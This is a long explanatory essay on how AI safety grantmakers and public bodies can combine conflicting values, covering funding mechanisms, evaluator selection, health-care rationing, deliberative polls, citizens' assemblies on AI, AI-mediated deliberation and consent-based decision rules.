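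The formula addresses free-riding. Suppose ten people each give $100 to a project that benefits them all. If one of them gives another dollar, the project's total funding rises by about $10. Giving that dollar is worthwhile for her if she gets at least 10 cents of benefit from each dollar the project receives. If the other nine benefit equally, the group gains at least $1 for each dollar spent, so her private decision matches the group's interest.

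This argument assumes that people act independently and that dollars are a fair measure of how much they benefit. Someone could split $100 across 100 accounts and turn it into $10,000. Rich people can still give more than poor people, and animals and future people count only if givers care about them. The central fund is also usually too small to pay the full amounts, so organisers scale them down.

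The ten-member panel's allocation can depend heavily on how members divide their gifts. If each member gives $100 to their favourite project, the formula allocates about $4.3 million of the $6 million to alignment research, $1.3 million to audits and $0.4 million to AI-welfare research. The largest group has half the members but controls over 70 percent of the money. If each member instead gives $50 to their favourite and $50 to standards, about $4.6 million goes to standards.

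Manifund used quadratic funding in August 2024 for a $200,000 round called EA Community Choice. It gave members of the effective altruism movement between $100 and $800 each to direct, with more for those who had been more involved. Their choices determined how Manifund divided another $100,000 in matching funds. Supplying the money made personal wealth less important, but the larger allocations gave more influence to active members, who tend to hold different priorities from the rest of the movement.

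The Effective Altruism Forum has held donation elections since 2023, in which users vote on how to share a pool of donations. In 2024 voters ranked the candidates. The organisers eliminated the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes, passed those votes to each voter's next choice, and repeated this until three remained. The three winners shared the pool in proportion to their votes.

In the ten-member panel, this rule would eliminate standards first because they are nobody's top choice. The other three projects would then get the same proportional shares as before, which score worse on every scale than giving all $6 million to standards. A public vote can therefore miss a compromise just as easily as a small panel can.

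### Strategic scores

Members may get more of what they want by hiding their preferences. In the example with Ruth and Daniel, Ruth spent her last $100,000 on standards. Her grants to alignment research were worth 18 to her and the standards grant was worth 7, a total of 25. If she had pretended not to care about standards, Daniel would have paid for them, and she could have spent the money on alignment research instead, raising her total to 31.

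If both did this, nobody would fund standards and each would get only 24. Honest evaluators can therefore do better together than dishonest ones, although each is tempted to let the other pay.

A newer funding platform reduces the unfairness by having people who want to fund the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets (Habryka, 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Ruth and Daniel would each pay $50,000 for standards, and each would get a total of 28. Ruth could still raise her total to 31 by hiding her interest in standards, so the rule is fairer to honest funders but does not remove the temptation to hide an interest.

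Evaluators also rely on trust. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026), who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, says that people can game the method to some extent, but not without making it obvious. He praises the fund for excluding those who try. This gives evaluators who want to take part again a reason to be honest, though slightly distorting a few scores is harder to detect than inventing them.

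Voting has the same weakness. In the ten-member panel, the five survival members could break the tie on points by ranking standards last, which would cut the score for standards from 20 to 10. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any rule for choosing one winner from people's rankings sometimes rewards dishonesty if at least three options can win, unless one person always decides.

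### Pressure on applicants

Applicants respond to the process too. Mowshowitz says the opening sections of his account of his first round, in 2021, still seem highly relevant. He listed what would help an organisation win money: asking for a lot, fitting into a familiar cause, telling a simple story about impact and knowing the right people. This differed from what he wanted organisations to do.

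The software itself rewarded large requests. By default, it assumed that the value of each further dollar fell in a straight line:

value of next dollar = value of first dollar × (1 − grant so far ÷ largest useful grant)

Suppose an evaluator stops when the next dollar is worth half as much as the first. An organisation that could use at most $100,000 gets $50,000, while one that could use $1 million gets $500,000. Evaluators could change the shape of the curve, but Mowshowitz thought such adjustments fell well short of removing the bias towards organisations with bigger plans. Organisations with modest plans therefore had a reason to invent bigger ones.

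In 2021 the fund had more money than good projects to spend it on. An applicant often needed only to persuade someone that its work was better than nothing, so evaluators mostly looked for reasons to say no. By 2026 that had changed, and Mowshowitz would gladly have given his choices far more money than the round had.

But lack of time has become a bigger problem. In 2026, evaluators had more than 200 applications to consider after the first round of filtering, and the fund expected them to spend about 30 hours on the work. That is about nine minutes per application, including meetings. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as many, and still felt rushed.

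When time is short, evaluators rely more on reputation and on claims they can check quickly. This can affect which values the grants serve. A group that tests AI models can point to published results, but a group trying to prevent tyranny 20 years from now has little to show yet. An evaluator may fund the testers even if she cares more about preventing tyranny. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their main interests, which should give them more time for the rest, but it also makes the result depend more on what those interests are.

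### The power to choose the evaluators

Whoever chooses the evaluators can shape the result before anyone scores a project. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, this is mainly Tallinn. In 2021 he looked for a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning people, then used some randomness to make the final choice. That year, the evaluator with the most money to direct had about twice as much as the one with the least.

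Tallinn also influences which applications the evaluators see. Applicants are guaranteed a place in the round only after winning a small, quick grant from someone whom Tallinn or a fund adviser has chosen to award such grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. The fund also gives evaluators Tallinn's philanthropic priorities. Shapira, who joined the main track in 2026, describes AI extinction risk as the first of these priorities in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026).

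Some evaluators return often. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) names Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz on the freedom track, and both served on it again in 2025. Experienced evaluators already know many of the applicants, but their values also continue to influence recommendations from one round to the next. Only six of the twelve evaluators in 2024 and nine of the twelve in 2025 agreed to make their names public, so outsiders cannot fully check which views the fund has represented. However, anonymity can make it easier for evaluators to reject a friend's application.

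How much one appointment matters depends on how the panel allocates money. Suppose the ten-member panel replaces one member who cares most about people alive now with one who cares most about long-run survival. Under majority voting, the members who prioritise survival now have six votes out of ten and can put the whole $6 million into alignment research. If each member directs an equal share, as in a simple version of the S-process, the new member moves only $600,000. The S-process therefore protects minority views better when the person choosing the panel is biased, although a minority view still needs at least one member on the panel to benefit.

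Lightcone Commons splits the power to appoint evaluators among several funders. For its first round, Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Funders can bring their own evaluators, choose whose advice to follow or pick projects themselves, and none can veto another's grants. A donor who cared mainly about workers or animals could therefore bring an evaluator who shared that concern.

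Evaluators on the platform earn 2 percent of the money they direct. This pays for work that many people now do in their spare time, but it also gives evaluators a reason to recommend what rich funders already like. Habryka invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to join as a funder. People who are exposed to the risks but do not have that much to give can apply for grants or try to persuade an evaluator, but they do not choose the evaluators.

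## What can deliberation settle?

A panel can argue before it votes or divides the money, as the evaluators in the S-process do. Deliberation is a structured exchange of reasons and evidence before a group decides. Sometimes it leads people to agree on the answer, and sometimes only on what the dispute is about. Sometimes the losing side accepts a decision it still thinks is wrong.

Health services had to face these differences long before AI safety funders did, because they regularly refuse to pay for treatments that would help someone.

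### Oregon's list

Around 1990 Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public programme that pays for poor people's health care, from people below 58 percent of the federal poverty level to everyone below that level. It planned to afford this by paying for fewer kinds of treatment. *Priority setting in health care* reports that a state commission sponsored 11 public hearings, 47 town meetings and a telephone survey to find out what people valued. The commission used what it learned to develop a scale for quality of life, then ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness.

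The ranking caused such an outcry that the state abandoned the method. In an invented example, an operation costs $5,000 and gives a dying patient 20 more healthy years, at $250 per year. A dental treatment costs $50 and does as much good as a quarter of a healthy year, at $200 per year, so it ranks higher. The arithmetic is correct, because $5,000 would treat 100 dental patients and produce the equivalent of 25 healthy years instead of 20. But many people would save the dying patient first.

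The ethicist Albert Jonsen called this impulse the "rule of rescue" in 1986. *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* recounts that Hadorn applied the idea to the anger in Oregon five years later. The state had to reorder its list substantially, and *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* says that life-saving treatments such as appendectomies moved above more efficient ones.

The commission asked people about their values before anyone could see the ranking those values would produce. People can sincerely accept a general principle and still reject what follows from it. Their anger at the ranking may have come from sympathy for patients who were easy to picture, or from a considered belief that small benefits to many people cannot outweigh a life. Discussing a draft of the ranking might have helped them work out which.

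The revised plan changed less than its supporters had hoped or its critics had feared. *The Ethics of Rationing of Critical Care Services* reports that there was no widespread rationing in Oregon, that the state's priority lists saved no money, and that no other state copied them.

### Accepting a decision one opposes

The philosopher Norman Daniels came to believe that theories of justice are too general to settle disputes like Oregon's. In 1997 he and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed a framework called accountability for reasonableness. It relies on a distinction between a right decision and a legitimate one, which *From General Principles to Procedural Values* explains. Someone who thinks a defendant is guilty can still accept a "not guilty" verdict as legitimate if the trial was fair.

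Daniels and Sabin set four conditions:

- **Relevance:** decision-makers rely on reasons that fair-minded people can accept as relevant.
- **Publicity:** anyone can find out what they decided and why.
- **Appeal:** people can challenge a decision, and decision-makers can revise it.
- **Enforcement:** voluntary or public regulation makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

On this account, fair-minded people want to cooperate on terms they can justify to one another. Daniel could argue for audits because they protect job applicants, but not because his brother owns an auditing firm. Ruth can accept that protecting applicants is a relevant reason and still give it less weight than he does. As *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* puts it, the relevance condition narrows the controversy without eliminating it.

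People may also disagree about which reasons are relevant. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* examines an Ontario programme for managing waiting times, in which experts and other stakeholders made decisions without the public. Nobody could tell whether ordinary people would have recognised the same reasons or applied them in the same way, so the programme only partly met the relevance condition. A panel of only alignment researchers would have a similar problem.

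The framework assumes that people can agree on fair procedures more easily than on principles. It also predicts that people will find decisions more acceptable if they can see the reasons. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* sets out a plan to evaluate the framework by auditing the English bodies that bought local health care. The prediction could fail, because an applicant who reads the reasons for a refusal may find them worse than she had imagined.

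### The Citizens Council

NICE, which assesses treatments in England, tried to bring the public into its value judgements through a Citizens Council, which began work in 2002. The council's members broadly represented the adult population of the United Kingdom. They heard and questioned expert witnesses and held discussions in small groups.

The Council considered general moral questions instead of particular drugs. In January 2008, NICE asked it whether advisory committees should take the severity of a disease into account, and if so how. Asking general questions is one answer to the objection that ordinary people cannot follow the technical details, because someone can think carefully about whether the sickest patients should come first without knowing how to read a clinical trial. An AI safety fund could likewise ask citizens how much priority to give people whom AI systems are already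 harming, and leave specialists to judge whether an audit would help those people.

The Council's power was limited. NICE says the Council did not contribute directly to guidance on treatments. NICE also chose the questions, and its board decided what to do with the answers. The Council produced fourteen reports, by Participedia's count, and the board used some of its conclusions in a document on the principles NICE's committees should follow. Atkinson and Sheard explain in *The public and patients* that NICE has since replaced the Council with a programme called NICE Listens.

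### What an AI safety fund would have to publish

*Accountability for Reasonableness as a Framework* extends the four conditions from health care to research. An AI safety fund could apply them like this:

| Condition | What the fund would publish |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The weight of each value system, whose views the weights reflect, and the reasons for each project's scores |
| Publicity | Every grant, every area it refuses to fund, and its evaluators' names and conflicts of interest |
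| Appeal | How to challenge a decision, who hears the challenge, and how many challenges have succeeded |
| Enforcement | A regular report by an outside reviewer on whether the fund followed its own rules |

If the panel put its $6 million into safety standards, it would publish its weights and all twelve scores, and admit that alignment research would have done more for long-run survival. If it had used weighted expected value, it would also explain how much the result depended on the multiplier it chose for the suffering scale. A critic could then challenge a particular number instead of guessing at the panel's motives.

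Existing funders meet some of these conditions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its grants but not the names of all its evaluators. Good Ventures did not list the areas it left in 2024, and Moskovitz explained the decision partly by the energy that controversial areas took. A researcher who lost her funding might believe him and still deny that his reason was relevant. He could answer that a private donor doesn't owe her the kind of justification that a health service owes a patient.

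Full publicity can also do harm. A grant description might reveal a weakness in a laboratory's security, and a public list of rejected applicants might hurt small organisations. The fund could withhold such details, explain why, and let the outside reviewer see everything. Appeals would also take up time that evaluators are already short of, so a fund that let every applicant appeal might have to hire more staff or consider fewer projects.

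People who do not exist yet can appeal a decision only through a trustee who guesses what they would want, and they cannot accept it as legitimate. So even if everyone alive accepted the decision, that would not settle whether the fund had treated future people fairly.

### Agreeing about what is in dispute

Even when discussion does not change people's favourites, it can make their votes easier to combine. In one version of the panel example, majority votes on three projects formed a cycle, so none could beat both of the others.

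That cannot happen when an odd number of voters can all place the options on the same line, and each voter has a favourite point on it and likes options less the further they are from that point in either direction. With such preferences, which economists call single-peaked, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option.

Discussion might lead the panel to such a line. Its members could notice that the projects differ in how well established the harm is. Audits deal with harm that is already happening, alignment research with a forecast disaster, and AI-welfare research with suffering that may not exist. The member who cares most about people alive now might then realise that she should rank AI-welfare research last.

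| Member's main concern | Ranking before discussion | Ranking after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run survival | Alignment, audits, AI welfare | Unchanged |
| People alive now | Audits, AI welfare, alignment | Audits, alignment, AI welfare |
| Suffering in any being | AI welfare, alignment, audits | Unchanged |

Alignment research now beats each of the other projects by two votes to one, although the three members still have three different favourites.

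*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) looked for this effect in nine Deliberative Polls covering thirteen issues. In a Deliberative Poll, organisers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefings and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the interview questions again.

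For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the rankings of the most participants, then calculated what share of participants that was. In the panel example, that share rises from two-thirds to 1. The table shows the average change in the real polls.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average change in the share |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as electricity supply in Texas | 7 | +0.141 |
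| Moderate, such as the goals of electricity policy | 3 | +0.116 |
| High, such as the future of the British monarchy | 3 | −0.006 |
| All | 13 | +0.101 |

Deliberation did not generally increase agreement on the answer. List and colleagues measured agreement by squaring the share of people who favoured each option and adding the squares, which gives 1 if everyone has the same favourite. This measure rose on only four of the thirteen issues and fell by 0.046 on average. But the option that could beat each of the others in a majority vote changed on eight issues, so deliberation often altered the result without bringing people closer to unanimity.

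On the ten issues where List and colleagues could compare them, participants who knew more at the end of the poll showed an average gain of 0.147, against 0.052 for those who knew less. This suggests that learning contributed to the gain, and that people were not simply copying politicians they liked. But nobody assigned participants to learn more or less, so the well-informed ones may have differed in other ways.

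AI risk gets far more attention now than electricity planning in Texas did. Professional evaluators have usually heard the main arguments already, so discussion may change their views little, as in the polls on well-known issues, where the average change was close to zero. A panel might gain more from discussing an unfamiliar subject such as AI welfare.

Even with a common line, the result is not neutral, because someone has to propose the line. If the chair had instead arranged the projects from those that restrict AI systems to those that protect them, audits would have been in the middle. The member concerned with suffering might then have ranked audits above alignment research, in which case audits would have beaten both rivals. A member might also reject either line because it leaves out what she cares about. Someone who thinks of AI systems as neglected victims will not want the debate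 to focus on how speculative their suffering is.

Discussion can also distort views. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, describes three ways this might happen in small groups: members' views may become more alike, the group may move towards the extreme it already leaned to, or some members may dominate the rest. Six evaluators who mildly prefer alignment research could come to prefer it strongly if they mostly hear one another's arguments. Deliberative Polls try to prevent these distortions with random groups, balanced briefings and moderators who make sure everyone speaks. Participants give their own answers at the end instead of a group verdict. A grants panel whose members all come from the same movement has less protection against these distortions.

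In *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive*, Fishkin (2025) argues that deliberation can reduce polarisation. He runs the Stanford laboratory that organises many deliberative polls, so he knows the evidence well but is not neutral. Polarisation can mean a gap between opposing camps or a whole group's shift towards one extreme, and deliberation could reduce the first while causing the second.

### What citizens have said about AI

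Several recent exercises have asked members of the public to deliberate about AI. EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, held one over four days in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. They received 734 replies, and 177 people offered to attend, of whom the organisers selected 40 by a weighted draw.

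Only 2.5 percent of the people invited had volunteered, and the volunteers differed from the other respondents. About 49 percent had a university-level education, compared with 44 percent of all respondents, and fewer were on the political right. The draw corrected some of these differences, but it could not supply the views of people who had ignored the letter.

The participants drew up 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. In the survey beforehand, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Loss of control was not among the assembly's five main issues, though its preamble included a call for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own.

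Participants rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. But people may not notice what a briefing leaves out, and the main expert speaker came from the EPFL AI Center, which also helped pay for the assembly. In one proposal, participants asked for lasting public funding for AI research and gave EPFL as an example of a possible recipient. They also ended with a more favourable view of AI. They may have reached both conclusions for good reasons, but outside organisers and a wider range of speakers would make that easier to believe.

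A control group makes changes of opinion easier to interpret, because news stories can also change people's minds during an assembly. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss Colorado's law on automated decisions. The organisers compared the national group with 273 people who did not take part, and the Colorado group with 67.

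Assemblies often agree on answers. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus. But people can agree more easily on recommendations that do not compete with one another. Even if the members of the panel all said that alignment research, audits and AI-welfare research deserve support, they would still disagree about who should get the $6 million.

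Technical difficulty has been less of an obstacle than some organisers feared. When the Finnish innovation fund Sitra opened an online discussion about AI in public services, it wondered whether participants would find the subject too hard or too remote. Sitra's *Summary* reports that they suggested more than 560 statements. The discussion included only 171 of these, plus 23 from the organisers. The number of suggestions does not show that participants understood the technology, and the organisers could also influence the debate through their choice of statements.

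Some deliberations also produce conditional answers, which can be more useful than a yes or no. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that can act for their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of using agents for important medical or financial tasks but were more open to doing so if users had to approve the final action. Outside academics and charities had checked the briefings for balance.

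Six companies, including Microsoft and Meta, helped organise that forum. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls it public consultation, which leaves the companies free to decide what to do with the results. Public bodies often keep the same freedom. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, after a three-month process that covered AI among other topics. The Commission said the recommendations would "inform" its work.

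The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang want a citizens' assembly to have a larger role. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes one that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang believe that the companies and governments racing to build advanced AI would all do better if everyone slowed down together, but that each fears the others will not. Each therefore needs proof that its rivals are keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness they all trust. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators hired by the companies can reassure a rival government.

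If they are right about the motives, an assembly could help even without the power to punish anyone. But if one government would rather race no matter what the others do, greater trust will not make it stop. An assembly would then need the power to enforce its decision, or the support of someone who had that power.

### Letting AI write the group's statement

Deliberation takes time, and skilled mediators are scarce. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) says the study involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and took place in April and May 2023.

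Participants first wrote down their opinions. One language model used these to draft group statements, and a second model predicted how strongly people would endorse each draft. Participants then criticised a statement, and the system revised it. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 percent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the process also left groups somewhat less divided on the answer itself. The system's first statements gave majority and minority opinions roughly proportional weight, but after the critiques it gave minorities more than their share. Some people would welcome this shift as a protection for minorities, but if a panel had already agreed on its weights, the shift would change the result without anyone deciding to.

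A statement can also win approval by avoiding the hard choice. Everyone on the panel could endorse "AI should be safe for people now and in the future" and still not know how to divide the money. The philosopher Volpe argued in 2025 that a system designed to find consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to follow the reasons wherever they lead. Another critic, Palomo Hernández, pointed out that choosing the system's training data and what it is trained to maximise already involves a view of what deliberation is for. If an AI company supplied the mediator for a debate about slowing AI development, participants would have good reason to ask who had made those choices.

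*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it, and AI sceptics were especially reluctant. An assembly on AI risk run with AI's help could therefore lose many of the people most worried about that risk.

*Habermolt* (2026) identifies participants' time as another limit. An AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but a citizen whose representative did all the listening would not learn much herself, and in the Deliberative Polls the gains were largest among participants who ended up knowing the most.

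### A donor who handed over the choice

Most of these groups could only advise, but in 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let 50 strangers decide what to do with €25 million of her inheritance. Her family founded the chemicals company BASF, and she said that being born into such wealth had given her a position of power that "contradicts every democratic principle", as ABC News' *Young heiress distributes millions to organizations that help improve Austrian society* reports.

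The council met in Salzburg over six weekends between March and June. Its members lived in Austria, were paid for their time and received advice from experts. They chose 77 organisations, according to The News International's *Group of Austrians picks 77 charities for fortune of heiress*, so the average grant was about €325,000. The recipients included women's refuges, homeless shelters and youth projects.

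Reports differ on the largest grant. The Irish Times (2024) says it was €1.07 million for Attac Austria, which campaigns for economic reform. Gulf News says grants went as high as €1.6 million and the Austrian Society for Nature Conservation received the most. Either way, no organisation got more than about 6 percent of the money. The council may have thought that many causes deserved support, or spreading the money may have been the easiest way for 50 people to agree.

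Engelhorn gave up the choice of recipients, but the council's German name, which means "Good Council for Redistribution", suggested from the start what the money was for. The council's project manager said that all the decisions aimed at a fairer society and supported people who faced discrimination. The same 50 people might have chosen very different recipients if the council's name had been about protecting future generations.

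This would be harder for citizens advising an AI safety funder, because they cannot easily check whether a deception detector will work on next year's models, whereas they can visit a homeless shelter and talk to the people who use it. The funder could ask citizens to set the weights for the three value systems and leave the project scores to specialists. The specialists would then have a great deal of influence over the grants, so citizens would need a chance to see the proposed grants and revise their weights. People in Oregon did not have that chance before the first ranking appeared.

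Handing over the choice does not necessarily protect a donor from criticism. The Reuters headline *Austrian heiress gives wealth to social, climate and left-wing groups* (2024) linked Engelhorn to the recipients' politics. Open Philanthropy's staff had warned Moskovitz of much the same risk when he suggested giving money to an independent body. Engelhorn seems not to have minded, and said it felt wonderful to share. A donor who worries about her reputation could forbid certain kinds of grant in advance, but with each rule she would take back some of the power she had offered to give away.

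## Can priorities be set by consent?

Voting and deliberation can both leave people bound by a decision they oppose. Under consent-based choice, an option passes only if no one entitled to object does. This would prevent a majority from overruling any panel member, but it would also let one member block a plan that all the others want.

### Four meanings of consent

People use the word "consent" for several different tests.

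| Kind of consent | An option passes if |
|---|---|
| Unanimous preference | Everyone prefers it to what would happen otherwise |
| No reasoned objection | Nobody can give a good reason why it would harm the group's aims |
| Hypothetical consent | People would agree to it if they were well informed or choosing under fair conditions |
| Actual consent to a risk | Everyone it would endanger has agreed to bear the danger |

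Suppose the panel will fund nothing unless its members agree, and someone proposes spending all $6 million on AI-welfare research. That research scores 0 for people alive now, so Daniel has no reason to prefer the plan to funding nothing. The plan would not set back anything he cares about either, so he might let it pass.

Around 1970, the Dutch engineer Gerard Endenburg developed a system of management in his family's electrical company, which he called sociocracy. Under this system, a group adopts a proposal when no member objects. The chair asks each member in turn whether they object, and an objection counts only if the member can explain how the proposal would get in the way of the group's aims. The group then tries to change the proposal to meet the objection, and usually sets a date to review whatever it decides.

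Members often find it easier to agree on a plan they can all tolerate than on one they all like best. Under a consent rule, Ruth could object that a plan leaves too little for preventing extinction, but not that she dislikes the director of an auditing firm. Someone still has to judge which reasons are good enough, and that person could use this power to overrule her. The rule also suits a company, whose members broadly share an aim, better than a panel whose members disagree about the aim.

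Hypothetical consent is useful when nobody can ask the people concerned. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would almost certainly agree. The veil-of-ignorance argument for dividing money between worldviews also relies on an agreement that nobody has made. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all".

Actual consent is the hardest standard to meet when many people are exposed to a risk. A volunteer in a drug trial can read about the side effects, ask questions and refuse to take part. Most of the world's population has not had a similar choice about advanced AI.

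### Why not always require unanimity?

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed the harm that members of a group may suffer when others overrule them against the time and effort members spend reaching agreement. Requiring more people to agree reduces the harm but increases the time and effort, which rise especially fast near unanimity because the last few voters can each demand large concessions. Buchanan and Tullock thought people should choose the decision rule that minimizes the two burdens combined.

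Suppose the ten-member panel needs k members to approve a plan, and its costs follow this invented formula:

total cost = s × (10 − k) + k²

The first part is the expected harm from being overruled, and s is larger for decisions that could hurt members more. The second part is the effort of reaching agreement. The total is lowest when six members, an ordinary majority, must agree if s is 12, and when all ten must agree if s is 20. The panel might therefore let a majority approve a small grant but require unanimity before it funds research that could endanger people outside the panel.

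For Buchanan and Tullock, majority rule is only one of many possible rules. They also thought people could agree unanimously on a rule more easily than on individual decisions, because people do not know which side they will be on in future disputes.

The political scientist Douglas Rae objected that unanimity protects people from harmful changes but not from harm caused by leaving things as they are. Suppose three members are each equally likely to support or oppose any change, independently of one another. Under majority rule, each gets the result she wants 75 percent of the time. If a change needs all three votes, the figure falls to 62.5 percent, because supporters usually lose.

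A strict rule therefore makes more sense when a bad change would be much worse than a missed opportunity. That is plausibly true of launching a system that could kill everyone, but usually not of choosing between two useful grants.

### How the default decides

Everyone compares a proposal with what happens if there is no agreement, which is why that default matters so much. The table shows whether all three members of the original panel would accept spending the whole $6 million on safety standards, an option that scores 42 on every scale.

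| Default | Long-run survival | People alive now | Suffering in any being | Would everyone accept standards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grants | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Proportional shares | 34.2 | 30 | 22.8 | Yes |
| Everything to alignment research | 60 | 24 | 18 | No, Ruth would refuse |
| Everything to audits | 6 | 60 | 6 | No, Daniel would refuse |
| Everything to AI-welfare research | 12 | 0 | 60 | No, the member concerned with suffering would refuse |

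The projects, the scores and the members' values are the same in every row, so the default alone decides whether standards pass.

When the default is no grants, everyone would accept standards, but also many other plans. Suppose Ruth makes the only proposal before a deadline and asks for all the money to go to alignment research. Daniel and the third member would score 24 and 18 instead of zero, so both would gain by accepting. If Daniel made the only proposal, he could get all the money for audits. Whoever controls the agenda can therefore gain almost as much as someone who controls the default.

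A decision made by consent can also be hard to undo. Once the panel has agreed to spend everything on alignment research, that plan may become the default for the next meeting. Any change would then lower the score for survival, so Ruth could block it. A panel can avoid this by letting decisions expire, but it must then agree on what happens when one expires.

If the panel cannot agree, a funder might default to equal shares because they seem fair, to last year's grants because organisations need stability, or to no grants because that puts pressure on everyone to agree. Each default benefits some members more than others, even if it is already in place, and the panel cannot choose one by consent without another default for that decision.

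### Holdouts and side payments

Even when a plan would benefit everyone, someone may refuse it to get a better deal. Suppose the default is proportional shares, and Ruth says she will reject standards unless $1 million of the money goes to alignment research. Moving that $1 million would change the scores from 42 on every scale to 45 for survival, 39 for people alive now and 38 for suffering. The other two would still do better than under the default, so they might give in.

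Ruth could push further, since she and Daniel would both still gain from any plan that moved less than $4 million to alignment research. At $4 million, Daniel would score 30, the same as under the default. But he could make demands of his own, and if everyone held out for too much, the panel would end up with proportional shares, which are worse for all of them than standards.

A group can weaken holdouts by setting a deadline or by letting a plan pass despite one objection, though the second also removes protection from someone whose objection is sincere. When the default is alignment research, Ruth's refusal differs from holding out because accepting the plan would be a loss by her own standards.

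The others could try to make up her loss with a side payment, but the money would have to come from outside the panel's budget, because 60 is the highest survival score that $6 million can buy. Suppose Daniel and the third member each have another $1 million, which they would otherwise spend on audits and AI-welfare research. They could offer to spend that $2 million on alignment research if the panel put $5 million into standards and its remaining $1 million into alignment research.

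| Use of all $8 million | Long-run survival | People alive now | Suffering in any being |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 63 | 34 | 29 |
| Deal | 65 | 47 | 44 |

All three would now have reason to agree, without changing their values.

### Moral trade

Toby Ord calls this kind of exchange moral trade. His article *Moral Trade* (2015) describes a vegetarian who thinks eating meat is wrong and a meat-eater who thinks rich people should give more to the poor. The meat-eater could become vegetarian if the vegetarian gave part of her income to charity. Each would think the world had become better, although they would still disagree about why.

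Donors on opposite sides can also stop cancelling each other out. If one plans to give $100,000 to a campaign for a law and another plans to give $100,000 to the campaign against it, they could both give the money to a charity they agree on instead. This might not appeal to a donor who expects her campaign to spend the money much more effectively than the opposing one.

In a moral trade, each side has to trust that the other will keep its promise, which is difficult when the promise covers private behaviour or many years. Each also has to trust that the other would have acted differently without the deal. If Ruth had already decided to support standards, Daniel would be giving something up for support he would have had anyway. Ruth has an incentive to exaggerate her reluctance, and she knows her own plans better than he does.

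Threats are a more serious problem. Someone could prepare to fund a harmful project only so that others will pay her to stop. If the panel treats that project as what would happen without an agreement, she can gain by making it worse for everyone else. People may even adopt extreme positions to win concessions.

The panel could refuse to pay people for promising to stop something they started in order to bargain, but it would then have to judge motives, which people can hide. It could also use a default that nobody can change by threatening others, such as the shares it set before negotiations began. Large public commitments, with money held by a third party until both sides have done what they promised, would make trades safer but more expensive to arrange.

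### May anyone impose a grave risk without consent?

A bargain between three funders leaves out the people who might die if AI goes wrong. Suppose a company thinks a training run has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives. The company's staff may have accepted that risk, but almost nobody else has.

Some people argue that the company must not go ahead, because it is wrong to expose people to a grave risk of death without their consent, and the training run would do this to nearly everyone. This argument does not depend on caring about future generations or showing that the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit. Similarly, a doctor may not test a dangerous drug on an unwilling patient even if she correctly expects it to help him.

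The usual objection is that this principle would forbid much of ordinary life, because anyone exposed to a risk could veto the activity that causes it. Pedestrians could veto driving, and one person who lived under a flight path and didn't accept the risk of a crash could close an airport.

Defenders can limit the principle to grave risks. The estimates Shulman and Thornley used put an average American's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe over the next decade at roughly six times the risk of dying in a car accident. But the AI estimate is speculative, and a risk of that size is not obviously grave enough for the principle to apply. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a different limit: exposing a person to a risk can be acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage, as a well-run road system might be.

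Contractualists develop a similar idea. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The principles must be justifiable to each person, but nobody has to have actually agreed to them. Scanlon compares individual complaints one at a time, so small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh a great harm to one.

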